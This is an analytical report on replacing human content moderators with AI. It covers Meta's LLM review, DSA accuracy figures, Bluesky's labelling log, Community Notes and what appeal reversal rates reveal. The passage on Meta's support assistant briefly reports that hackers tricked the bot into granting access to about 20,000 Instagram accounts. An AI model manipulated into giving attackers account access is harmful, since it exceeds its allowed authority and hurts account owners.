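The most favourable evidence for newer AI comes from Meta, where AI already did about half of all content review by June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). In December 2025, Meta said that the latest LLMs had outperformed both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. In March 2026, it described more early tests in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026). It said its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, reduced the error rate by more than 60%, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

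Meta made a broader but more modest claim in November. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company telling the Guardian that, on average, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. This average is a better guide than the March result, which covers one kind of content that Meta chose to publicise.

Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, which is roughly the precision Meta reports for all its removals. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, an AI system with these average gains would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. The improvement is modest for a single post, but a platform of Meta's size would avoid many mistakes.

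Meta hasn't said how many posts it tested, which languages they were in, what kinds of violation they covered or who decided the right answers. If people labelled the test posts, as they do for Meta's regular estimates of precision, an AI system could beat ordinary reviewers because the labellers took more care over each post than reviewers with long queues can. Meta said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure how much rule-breaking content people see. If it used similar models to label the test posts, an AI system could score well partly because its errors match errors in the labels.

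Meta also credits LLMs in regular use with reducing nudity on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. Its estimate of the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This evidence is useful because it measures what remained on the platform after moderation. But some of the fall may come from the new way of measuring prevalence, just as changes in reviewer training had moved Meta's earlier estimates. The estimate also doesn't measure how many harmless pictures the LLMs removed.

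### A share of all posts or a share of removals

Meta's claim that it removed less than 0.1% of content incorrectly refers to a percentage of everything people posted in three months, almost all of which was harmless and stayed up. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of removals that were wrong. A smaller platform that received a million posts and removed 900, all wrongly, could make the same claim, because 900 is 0.09% of a million.

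For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put its precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. This is the relevant error rate for someone whose post has been removed. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, gives Meta's own counts for that quarter as over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

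Neither percentage counts missed violations, so we also need to know a system's recall.

### The accuracy that platforms report in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported figures for advertisements separately. The rows are ordered from lowest to highest recall.

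| Platform | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.15% | 86.35% | 98.92% |
| Facebook | 52% | 96% | 100% |
| Instagram | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| LinkedIn | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Pinterest | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| TikTok | 93.8% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Snapchat | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| X | 98.65% | 99.8% | 98.84% |
| YouTube (ads) | 99.96% | 96.27% | 97.7% |

Facebook's software had an accuracy that rounds to 100%, but its recall was 52%, so it missed nearly half the violations. YouTube's recall was only 0.15%, with a precision of 86%. If a system with YouTube's figures reviewed a million posts, 10,000 of which broke a rule, it would catch 15 violations, miss 9,985 and remove about two harmless posts. It would still make 990,013 correct decisions, an accuracy of 99.0%, because it would leave 989,998 harmless posts alone. A system that removed nothing would make only 13 fewer correct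 decisions.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is probably too low to describe the platform as a whole. The company reported about 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in those six months, not counting ads. If software accounted for even half of these actions, that recall would imply more than eight billion violations. YouTube may have used an unusual sample or its own definition of recall.

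The platforms seem to have used very different samples in general. If a platform calculated all three figures from the same posts, we can work out what share of those posts broke a rule. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and b the share of violations in the sample. Missed violations make up b(1 − R) of all posts, and wrongful removals make up bR(1 − P)/P. Together they are all the errors, or 1 − A, so

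b = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

This gives about 1% for YouTube, 75% for X and 96% for TikTok. Snapchat comes out at 145%, which is impossible, so its figures can't all come from one set of posts. They may be averages over different countries or kinds of content.

A random sample of TikTok posts would probably not be 96% violations. TikTok and X may have tested their software mainly on posts that somebody had already flagged. Recall on those posts leaves out every violation that nobody noticed, so it will look much better than recall on the whole platform. X and YouTube reported almost the same accuracy, but we can't use their figures to determine which platform moderates better. The figures also cover only automated systems, and a fair comparison with moderators would require both to judge the same posts.

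### Where people still do better

The best-supported human advantage is understanding context. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), AI moderation models averaged an F1 of 0.92 on artificial hate-speech examples but did significantly worse on some collections of posts that people had labelled. The artificial examples may have been easier because their hostility was more explicit. Zefr's reviewers also recognised meanings that its models missed, such as the lawn-care joke in "grass dealer".

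Developers can reduce moderators' advantage by giving the software more information. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), researchers had LLMs write background information about each post, which raised F1 by up to 3 points on text and up to 6 on posts that combined text with images. In Davidson's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned replies and likes more often when both posts contained the same slur, so the model could use context it was given. Moderators will probably keep their advantage longest where the context comes from outside the platform's data, such as a local feud behind an apparently friendly comment.

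People may also do better just after an unexpected event, but the evidence is less direct. Editors on the German news site did better relative to the algorithm on days of surprising news, and the model of river temperatures often made wrong predictions with high confidence for unfamiliar rivers. None of the moderation comparisons here tested people and software on posts about an event that was new to both. Meta expects AI to have the advantage where scammers and drug sellers keep changing their tactics, and says its new systems can respond faster to events and keep up with new slang. It hasn't published a test of this claim.

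The case for human reviewers is stronger in languages that AI companies serve less well. Levi and colleagues found that their models generally did worse on non-English videos. The models in *Multi3Hate* agreed more with American labels than with those from other countries, so a model can process a language well and still apply another culture's standards. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but these figures measure coverage, not accuracy. Dupré reports that unnamed employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts.

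The employees gave no error rates, and they may mostly hear about cases that went wrong. But both they and Meta's average could be right. Suppose 90% of mistakes occur in widely used languages. If AI cut those by 20% and increased mistakes in other languages by 50%, the total would still fall by 13%. Separate figures for each language would settle the question, and the EU rules require them. According to Trujillo and colleagues, only Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 official EU languages, while X reported on seven. Human reviewers have an advantage only if the platform employs someone who knows the language.

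There is much less evidence that people do better on clear violations. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 99% of the videos involving drugs, alcohol or tobacco, while Zefr's reviewers found 98%. Davidson's models usually agreed with people when one post was much more offensive than the other. Software can also combine signals that a reviewer would see separately. Meta gives the example of someone who logs in to an account from a new location, then changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the account.

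Moderators' accuracy is hardest to demonstrate on borderline posts, even though platforms often send these posts to them. If experienced moderators disagree about a post, one moderator's decision may be no more reliable than the model's. Platforms could test this by asking several moderators to judge the same borderline posts independently. If the moderators agree with each other more often than they agree with the model, they probably share knowledge of the rules or the context that the model lacks.

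## How do companies divide these decisions between people and machines?

The largest platforms let software make most moderation decisions. People write the rules, label examples for the software to learn from, review some of the cases it can't settle and hear appeals. LLMs are now taking over much of the review, and at Meta they reportedly do about half of the review work that used to go to people.

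### One post, step by step

Platforms keep the details of their systems private, but a typical system has six steps. Suppose someone posts a picture of pills with a caption offering them for sale.

1. **Matching.** Software compares the picture with ones the platform has already banned. It reduces each picture to a short code that barely changes if someone resizes the picture or adjusts its colours. Meta's PDQ, which anyone can download, uses codes of 256 bits and normally treats two pictures as copies if 31 bits or fewer differ.
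2. **Scoring.** If nothing matches, classifiers estimate the probability that the post belongs to each of several classes, and fixed rules turn the scores into actions. For example, the social network Bluesky has published code that labels a picture as self-harm if the classifier's score is at least 0.96, according to Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*.
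3. **LLM check.** An LLM compares the post with the written rule. EMARKETER reports that Meta uses LLMs to take posts out of its human review queues when it is sure they break no rule.
4. **Queue.** Posts that are still undecided wait for a reviewer, along with some of those that users have reported.
5. **Action.** The platform removes the post, limits its reach, puts a warning on it or leaves it alone.
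6. **Notice.** The platform tells the author what it did and why, and usually how to appeal. In the European Union it must also send a record of the decision to a public database.

The LLM check makes a second look affordable for far more posts. In the earlier example, an error cost 0.30 and a human review cost 0.15, so review was never worthwhile. In Zefr's test of video screening, one of the two most accurate models cost about a thirty-fifth as much as the human reviewers. If an LLM check cost that fraction of the human review in the example and had the same 10% error rate, it would be worthwhile for any score between about 0.11 and 0.89. This assumes that the LLM is no worse on borderline posts than on others, which is probably too generous.

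Meta says it orders its human review queue by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. One simple way to combine these is to multiply them, as with these three invented posts:

| Post | Probability of a violation | Harm per view | Views still to come | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | 0.5 | 3 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
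| Threat against a neighbour | 0.3 | 10 | 200 | 600 |
| Nude photograph | 0.9 | 1 | 500 | 450 |

The scam goes first, even though the software has higher confidence in its judgement of the photograph. The formula handles the threat poorly, because most of the threat's harm comes from a single view, the neighbour's. A platform therefore needs a separate queue for threats or a much higher harm figure for them. A review also achieves less the longer a post waits. If half of a post's remaining views come in every six hours, a reviewer who gets to it after a day can prevent only a sixteenth of the views that an immediate review could have prevented.

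The best public descriptions of a reviewer's work come from journalists and former staff. *The Trauma Floor*, Casey Newton's 2019 report for The Verge, describes moderators at a Facebook contractor in Arizona who worked through a queue of posts in a program called the Single Review Tool. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, measured by auditing a sample of each moderator's decisions. A former TikTok moderator alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that moderators had no more than 25 seconds for each video and watched several at once. Both accounts are several years old.

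### What Bluesky's public log reveals

Bluesky publishes a log of its moderation decisions, so outsiders can check how long each one took. Its moderation service mostly labels posts instead of removing them. Each label has a default effect, such as hiding the post or showing a warning first, but users can change many of these defaults.

Singh and colleagues collected 10.7 million labels that the service put on posts in 2025 and measured the time between each post and its label. They also judged about 111 posts for each of nine labels to see how many were harmful.

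| Label | Posts | Median delay | Share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Nudity | 271,246 | 8.1 seconds | 94% |
| Graphic media | 93,788 | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Takedown | 214,079 | 8.5 hours | not tested |
| Rude | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 51% |
| Threat | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 67% |

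Singh and colleagues infer that software applied most of the labels that appeared within seconds and that people were more involved in the slow ones. The first inference is strong, since no team of people could label millions of pictures that quickly. The second is weaker, because a long delay might also mean that nobody reported the post for a week. But in its report for 2025, Bluesky confirms that people applied the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance, as well as 18% of the nudity labels and 8% of the self-harm labels. Those percentages fit the long delays on a minority of nudity and self-harm posts. About 94% of all labels on posts were of kinds that usually appeared within seconds.

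These delays don't measure how long a moderator spends on a decision. A post labelled after eight days may have taken someone only 20 seconds to judge.

The lower figures for rudeness and intolerance are also weak evidence that people make worse decisions than software. Almost all the posts labelled as rude were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have had access to. The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 91% of original posts of all kinds, but on only 72% of replies.

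Missed violations were the larger problem. Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 11% to 41%. All six had labels that software usually applies. Software had caught six of the ten harmful posts of those kinds, while moderators had caught none of the other 17. Moderators can judge context only in posts they see, and at Bluesky those are mostly posts that someone has reported.

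To find out why software missed some pictures, the researchers looked for unlabelled posts that closely resembled 336 labelled ones, and applied the published rules to the posts they found. Both Bluesky and the rules had missed 36 harmful posts. In 22 of them, the classifier had detected something, but its score was below the threshold. In the other 14, it gave high scores only to classes that no rule used, including cleavage and shirtless men. Lowering the thresholds would catch more of the first group, but would also label more harmless pictures. Bluesky may have ignored the other classes on purpose, since a picture of a shirtless man is usually harmless. People set the thresholds and decide which classes the rules use, so they influence millions of automatic decisions.

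### The first large shift, in 2020

Platforms first tried moderating with far fewer people in March 2020, when the pandemic sent reviewers home. YouTube let software remove more videos without human review and warned that it would make more mistakes. To reduce the harm, it mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to a channel's removal, unless it was highly confident that a video broke the rules. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half.

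Removals nearly doubled mainly because YouTube chose to risk more wrongful removals rather than miss more violations. The figures therefore reflect only what the software did at a deliberately strict setting. By September, YouTube was returning more of the work to people.

In March 2020, Facebook also warned that it had too few moderators and would use AI to sort users' reports, some of which no person would see. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that three years later Facebook still wasn't fully reviewing everything users flagged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that the emergency automation must be temporary. By July 2026, the group had published York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).

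### Meta's move from contractors to LLMs

Meta has long paid outside companies such as Accenture to review posts. On 19 March 2026, it said it would soon reduce this work and rely on more advanced AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The change was to take "the next few years", and Meta said it would introduce each system only once that system consistently outperformed existing methods. AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams. People would keep the most complex and consequential decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's experts would also still write the policies and design, train and evaluate the AI systems, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

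The change was faster than that timetable suggested. In June, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced about half of all human review requests. Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Hutchinson's headline misleadingly says Meta will replace 90% of its review staff, but the target refers to tasks, and only for some types of content. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says LLMs had taken over the first half in 2025, while Hutchinson describes that as the situation in June 2026.

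The "half" refers to cases that would otherwise have gone to a person. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 posts, of which software decides 900 and people review 100. If LLMs take over half of the human reviews, the automated share of all decisions rises only from 90% to 95%, but the reviewers' work falls by half. If LLMs take over nine-tenths, people decide 10 of the 1,000 posts.

Meta's LLMs learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, heise online reports. The company had been using Google's Gemini and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A company that stops using human reviewers also stops producing new examples of human judgement for its models to learn from. Rules and slang change, so Meta will have to keep paying people to judge some posts even if its LLMs are more accurate on average.

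Job cuts went well beyond contractors. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, including some in the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Reuters later found that Meta had considered shrinking many teams across the company by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents. Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, as The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* recounts. The plan shows that Meta had overestimated how soon AI could replace employees, though it covered staff in general and so isn't direct evidence about moderation.

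Meta also gave AI some authority over accounts. The support assistant it launched in March can reset passwords and report posts for users. Hutchinson reports that hackers later tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Criminals trick human support staff too, but on a shared system they can repeat the same trick thousands of times before anyone fixes the flaw.

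On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published complaints from Meta employees, who described the change as a mess, with "skeleton teams" left to moderate and some teams disbanded. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, even if they know someone at the company. Reports of the article differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams still have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says layoffs cut some by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would now have 15 to 20 people in the first version and 10 to 15 in the second.

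A monitoring group called Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate, bdnews24 reports. The count covers only takedowns that the group recorded, so it could have risen because more people knew where to report them. It also doesn't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes, or whether a person or an AI system made each decision.

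Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules, that claims of political bias are baseless, and that users can appeal. It also said that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people, but its public reply gave only averages. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board had already asked for more detailed evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the potential benefits but warned that AI still has trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

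### Automating the review of new products

Meta has also automated much of its internal product risk review, which checks new features for threats to privacy and other harms before launch. Human reviewers previously had to approve most changes. According to internal documents described in an NPR report (WYSU, 2025), Meta expected to automate up to 90% of these assessments across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of risks and required changes. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) describes the plan as replacing staff who review privacy and societal risks.

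Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping people for new and complex ones. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions on sensitive subjects, such as risks to young people.

A product review is harder to treat as low-stakes than a decision about one post, because a mistake can affect everyone who uses the feature, and withdrawing the feature later may not undo the harm. The automated decision also relies on the questionnaire answers of a product team that wants to launch, and an experienced reviewer might ask about something those answers leave out. Many of the changes are probably minor, though, and approving them automatically would leave reviewers more time for the rest. The plan's safety therefore depends largely on how reliably Meta can identify the low-risk changes.

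### Why public records of automation conflict

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and says automated detection technology accounted for over 97% of them (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). It removed the rest, up to about 5.6 million videos, in other ways. The 97% may include videos that software detected and then sent to a person for the decision. In August 2025, the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

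The EU database should make this clearer, because for every action a platform must state separately whether software found the post and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a person. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of the database's records from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports for the same period.

| Platform | What the database records | What the platform's own report says |
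|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% of decisions fully automated | A similar share automated |
| Facebook and Instagram | No decisions fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% found by people, then decided partly by software | Very high levels of full automation |
| X | Almost no automation | About 21 million actions on its own initiative, none of them in the database |

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "fully automated". Suppose a moderator bans a picture and matching software then removes 10,000 copies. One company might record the removals as fully automated because nobody looked at the copies, while another might record them as partly automated because a person judged the original. The share of full automation would be 100% at the first company and zero at the second, even though the process is the same. Trujillo and colleagues want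 clearer definitions for this reason, although they say they can't tell from the data why any particular platform's records conflict.

X's records have other problems. The company sent the database only about 220,000 records, all concerning allegedly illegal content, and left out the millions of posts it removed under its own rules. It labelled the content in almost all these records as synthetic media, meaning that software generated or altered it. According to the records, X handled nearly every case on the day the content appeared, without any automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X's own report was much more detailed and consistent, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepared the report and the records.

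For these reasons, we can't use the database to determine whether X uses more human judgement than TikTok. Bluesky's log is more useful because it records when each label appeared, which outsiders can compare with the time of the post. If a label appears two seconds after a post, software almost certainly applied it, however the platform defines automation.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which X launched in 2021, gives the final decision to users. Volunteers write short notes adding context to posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The post itself stays up. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking programme with a similar system.

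X has published the method. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term captures viewpoint. It is positive when the note suits the user's side and negative when it doesn't. The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings and uses i_n to decide whether the note appears.

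For example, suppose 90 raters belong to one side (f_u = 1) and ten to the other (f_u = −1), and ignore μ and i_u. All 90 find note A helpful and none of the ten do, so i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0, which gives i_n = 0.5. Seventy per cent of each side find note B helpful, so its i_n is 0.7. Note B gets the higher score, although 90% of all raters find note A helpful and only 70% find note B helpful.

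This protects against one side outvoting the other, but it is slow. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) reports that in the system's first four years, only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, and that the note took 26 hours on average to appear. Some of the other notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary, but the paper also cites a campaign group's finding that 74% of accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 US election never reached users. If half of a post's remaining views come in every six hours, as in the earlier example, about 95% of its views will happen before a note appears at 26 hours.

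In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI systems propose Community Notes, while users' ratings still determine which ones appear. In one experiment that Mohammadi and Yasseri describe, people rated notes from an LLM trained on Community Notes data as significantly more helpful than volunteers' notes on the same posts.

Mohammadi and Yasseri tested a smaller role for AI. They asked 893 people to write a note and then revise it after feedback from GPT-4, which supported the note's argument, argued against it or simply restated it. Another 1,354 people, who identified as Republicans or Democrats, rated the notes before and after revision. Feedback made the notes more helpful. Counterarguments improved them most, even though people were less willing to engage with them. The ratings measured helpfulness to readers, so a persuasive but inaccurate note could have scored well.

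AI drafting will speed up the system only if writing notes causes much of the delay. Mohammadi and Yasseri say that requiring agreement between raters with different viewpoints slows the system substantially, and a better draft still has to wait for ratings. If AI drafts many more notes and the number of raters stays the same, each note could wait longer. The most useful AI notes would then be those that raters on both sides accept quickly.

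### Cost, speed and harm to moderators

Companies may automate review to save money, speed it up, and spare people from disturbing material. The Financial Times's sources said that Meta's change would save billions of dollars a year and was mainly meant to help fund its AI spending. Meta denies this and says the purpose is better moderation. Both could be true, since a system can be cheaper and also make fewer mistakes. The motives matter most when they conflict, for example if an LLM is cheaper but less accurate in a language that few users speak. Meta's promise to wait until AI consistently does better would protect those users only if Meta tests each language separately.

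Speed is a stronger reason to automate decisions about some kinds of content than others. Bluesky's software usually labels pornography before many people can see it, which human reviewers working through a queue could not do. Speed is a weaker reason to automate decisions about a rude reply that needs context, because acting in five seconds doesn't help if the decision is wrong.

Harm to moderators is well documented. Elton quotes Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years and saw pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta and a contractor, medical reports filed in 2024 included diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former moderators. People who join a lawsuit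 are more likely than others to have suffered harm, so these diagnoses can't show how common such harm is among moderators. But they are enough to make exposure a serious drawback of human review, and comparisons of price and accuracy usually omit it.

Aswad and colleagues say one of the main benefits of Meta's plan is that it would spare reviewers "some of the most odious and harmful content". This is also one of the easier benefits to achieve, because software is often good at recognising explicit pictures. At Bluesky, human moderators are more involved in handling threats and insults than pornography. Meta's plan also covers advertisements, which are usually much less distressing to review than violent videos, so the reason there must be cost, speed or accuracy rather than concern for moderators.

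Automation can also shift exposure to other workers, because someone has to label disturbing examples before a model can learn to recognise them. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 investigation by Time, which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for labelling some of the most extreme material used to train an earlier model behind ChatGPT. One set of labels can be used for millions of later decisions, so total exposure should still fall. But the remaining moderators may find their work more distressing if software handles the spam and mild nudity and leaves them only threats and abuse. A platform could limit this by mixing easier posts into their queues, which would also provide new human decisions to check the software against.

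## Does human review on appeal correct the mistakes?

Appeals correct many mistakes, but only in contested decisions, and most users never contest one. In two years under the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that had made them. The platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). We can't tell from this figure how many moderation decisions were wrong, or whether the corrections depended on human judgement or would have resulted from any second review.

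### From notice to court

The Act, as published by the Council of the EU, gives users several ways to contest a platform's decision, such as the removal of a photographer's picture for nudity.

1. The platform must tell the photographer what it did, which rule it applied, whether it used software to find the picture or decide about it, and how to contest the decision. It owes no such notice for deceptive bulk advertising.
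2. The photographer has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge.
3. The photographer can also go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The body normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing, but its decision isn't binding.
4. The photographer can go to court at any stage.

Someone who reported a post has the same right to complain if the platform leaves it up. Most small companies are exempt from the second and third steps.

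Platforms may fully automate the first decision, but they may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and suitably qualified staff must supervise those decisions. This wording doesn't clearly require anyone to study each complaint afresh. If an LLM recommends an answer and a reviewer approves it in five seconds, a person has taken part, but automation bias could leave the answer almost unchecked.

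The number of complaints doesn't make human review impossible. TikTok handled 15.4 million in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tabulates the platforms' own reports. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 128,000 hours, or roughly 140 full-time reviewers working for six months.

Little is public about how platforms apply the rule. The Act requires them to report how many complaints they received, what they decided and the median time they took, but not how long a person spent on each case or how often reviewers rejected the software's advice. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that the ways Meta lets users challenge moderation decisions don't comply with the Act. The finding doesn't establish that Meta decides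 complaints by software alone.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome. Maynard gives rates ranging from 10% for YouTube and 12% for Snapchat to 46% for TikTok, 67% for Amazon and 94% for the fashion retailer Shein.

These differences don't show that Shein makes nine times as many mistakes as YouTube. A seller may get a removed listing restored by sending a missing document, and the first decision could still have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints. If many of the complaints it receives are hopeless, its reversal rate will be low however well it moderates. A strict reviewer would also produce a low rate, and we can't distinguish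 between these explanations using the figures.

### What outside bodies could examine

Outside reviewers often disagree with platforms, but they make most of their published decisions without reviewing the content. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report*. It made 10,285 decisions but examined the content in only 2,907 of them, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those 2,907.

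| Subject of the dispute | Cases examined | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform sent no usable material and the user won by default. Counting these as ordinary wins raises the users' win rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard's finding that 85.5% of outside disputes went against the platforms has the same problem, since it doesn't separate default decisions from reviewed ones. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases.

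Default decisions are most common in disputes over suspended accounts, where users may have the most to lose. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. If the bakery in the earlier example disputed its suspension, it would probably win without anyone judging its case, and Meta could still keep the account closed. Decisions took 65 days on average, so even a win might come too late to save much of the bakery's trade.

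Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a correction, because platforms can ignore the decision. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, another dispute body, where two of them work. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in about 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Users who complained about Meta's platforms got what they wanted less than 7% of the time.

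The cases that reach these bodies are also far from typical. Appeals Centre Europe examined 2,100 cases about content left up, and more than 1,000 of them came from three campaign groups that collect examples of hate speech. The centre's 63% overturn rate is good evidence that platforms leave up many posts that break their own rules, but it can't be the error rate for everything they leave up.

### Why a 30% reversal rate is not a 30% error rate

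A reversal rate depends on who appeals. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated authors who appeal, and b the share of other authors who appeal. If the second reviewer makes no mistakes, the reversal rate is

ea / [ea + (1 − e)b].

This equals e only if both groups of authors are equally likely to appeal. Here are three imaginary platforms that each remove a million posts, receive 50,000 appeals and reverse 15,000 of the removals:

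| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 30,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Wrongly treated authors who appeal | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Other authors who appeal | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 50% | 15% | 4% |

The three platforms would publish identical appeal figures, even though C makes 13 times as many mistakes as A. The reversal rate, which Maynard calls the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate", covers only the 50,000 appealed removals and leaves out the other 950,000.

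Real appeal rates can be about this low. Trujillo and colleagues report that TikTok counted 258.7 million moderation actions in the second half of 2025, excluding those that followed outside notices. Its 15.4 million complaints equal about 6% of that number.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that reversals set a minimum for the number of mistakes. They give the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have broken that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as new evidence or goodwill. The minimum holds whatever people's reasons for appealing, because mistakes that nobody appealed can only raise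 the total.

For the three imaginary platforms, the error rate is at least 1.5%. Reviewers also confirmed on appeal that 35,000 removals were correct, so the rate can't exceed 96.5%. Appeal records alone can't narrow this range.

TikTok's reversals equal about 2.8% of the actions it reported, which is more than the 2.4% error rate implied by the 97.6% precision it reported for its automated systems. The two figures may not conflict, because some complaints may concern human decisions, earlier actions or posts that TikTok left up. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta warn that when reversals seem too high, the most likely explanation is this kind of mismatch between the reversals and the decisions they are compared with. TikTok could find out whether the figures conflict by matching each reversal to the original decision.

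A falling reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean that moderation has improved either. If platform B became stricter about appeals and reversed only 5,000 of its 50,000 challenged removals, its reversal rate would drop from 30% to 10% and 10,000 more harmless posts would stay down. The Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. A platform could therefore report the share of decisions that nobody overturned, and would look more accurate each time it rejected a valid appeal.

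Reversal rates are more useful for spotting a sudden change on one platform. When YouTube let software remove more videos in 2020, the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, as we would expect if more of the removals were wrong. But a change in who appealed could also have contributed.

### Missed violations and random audits

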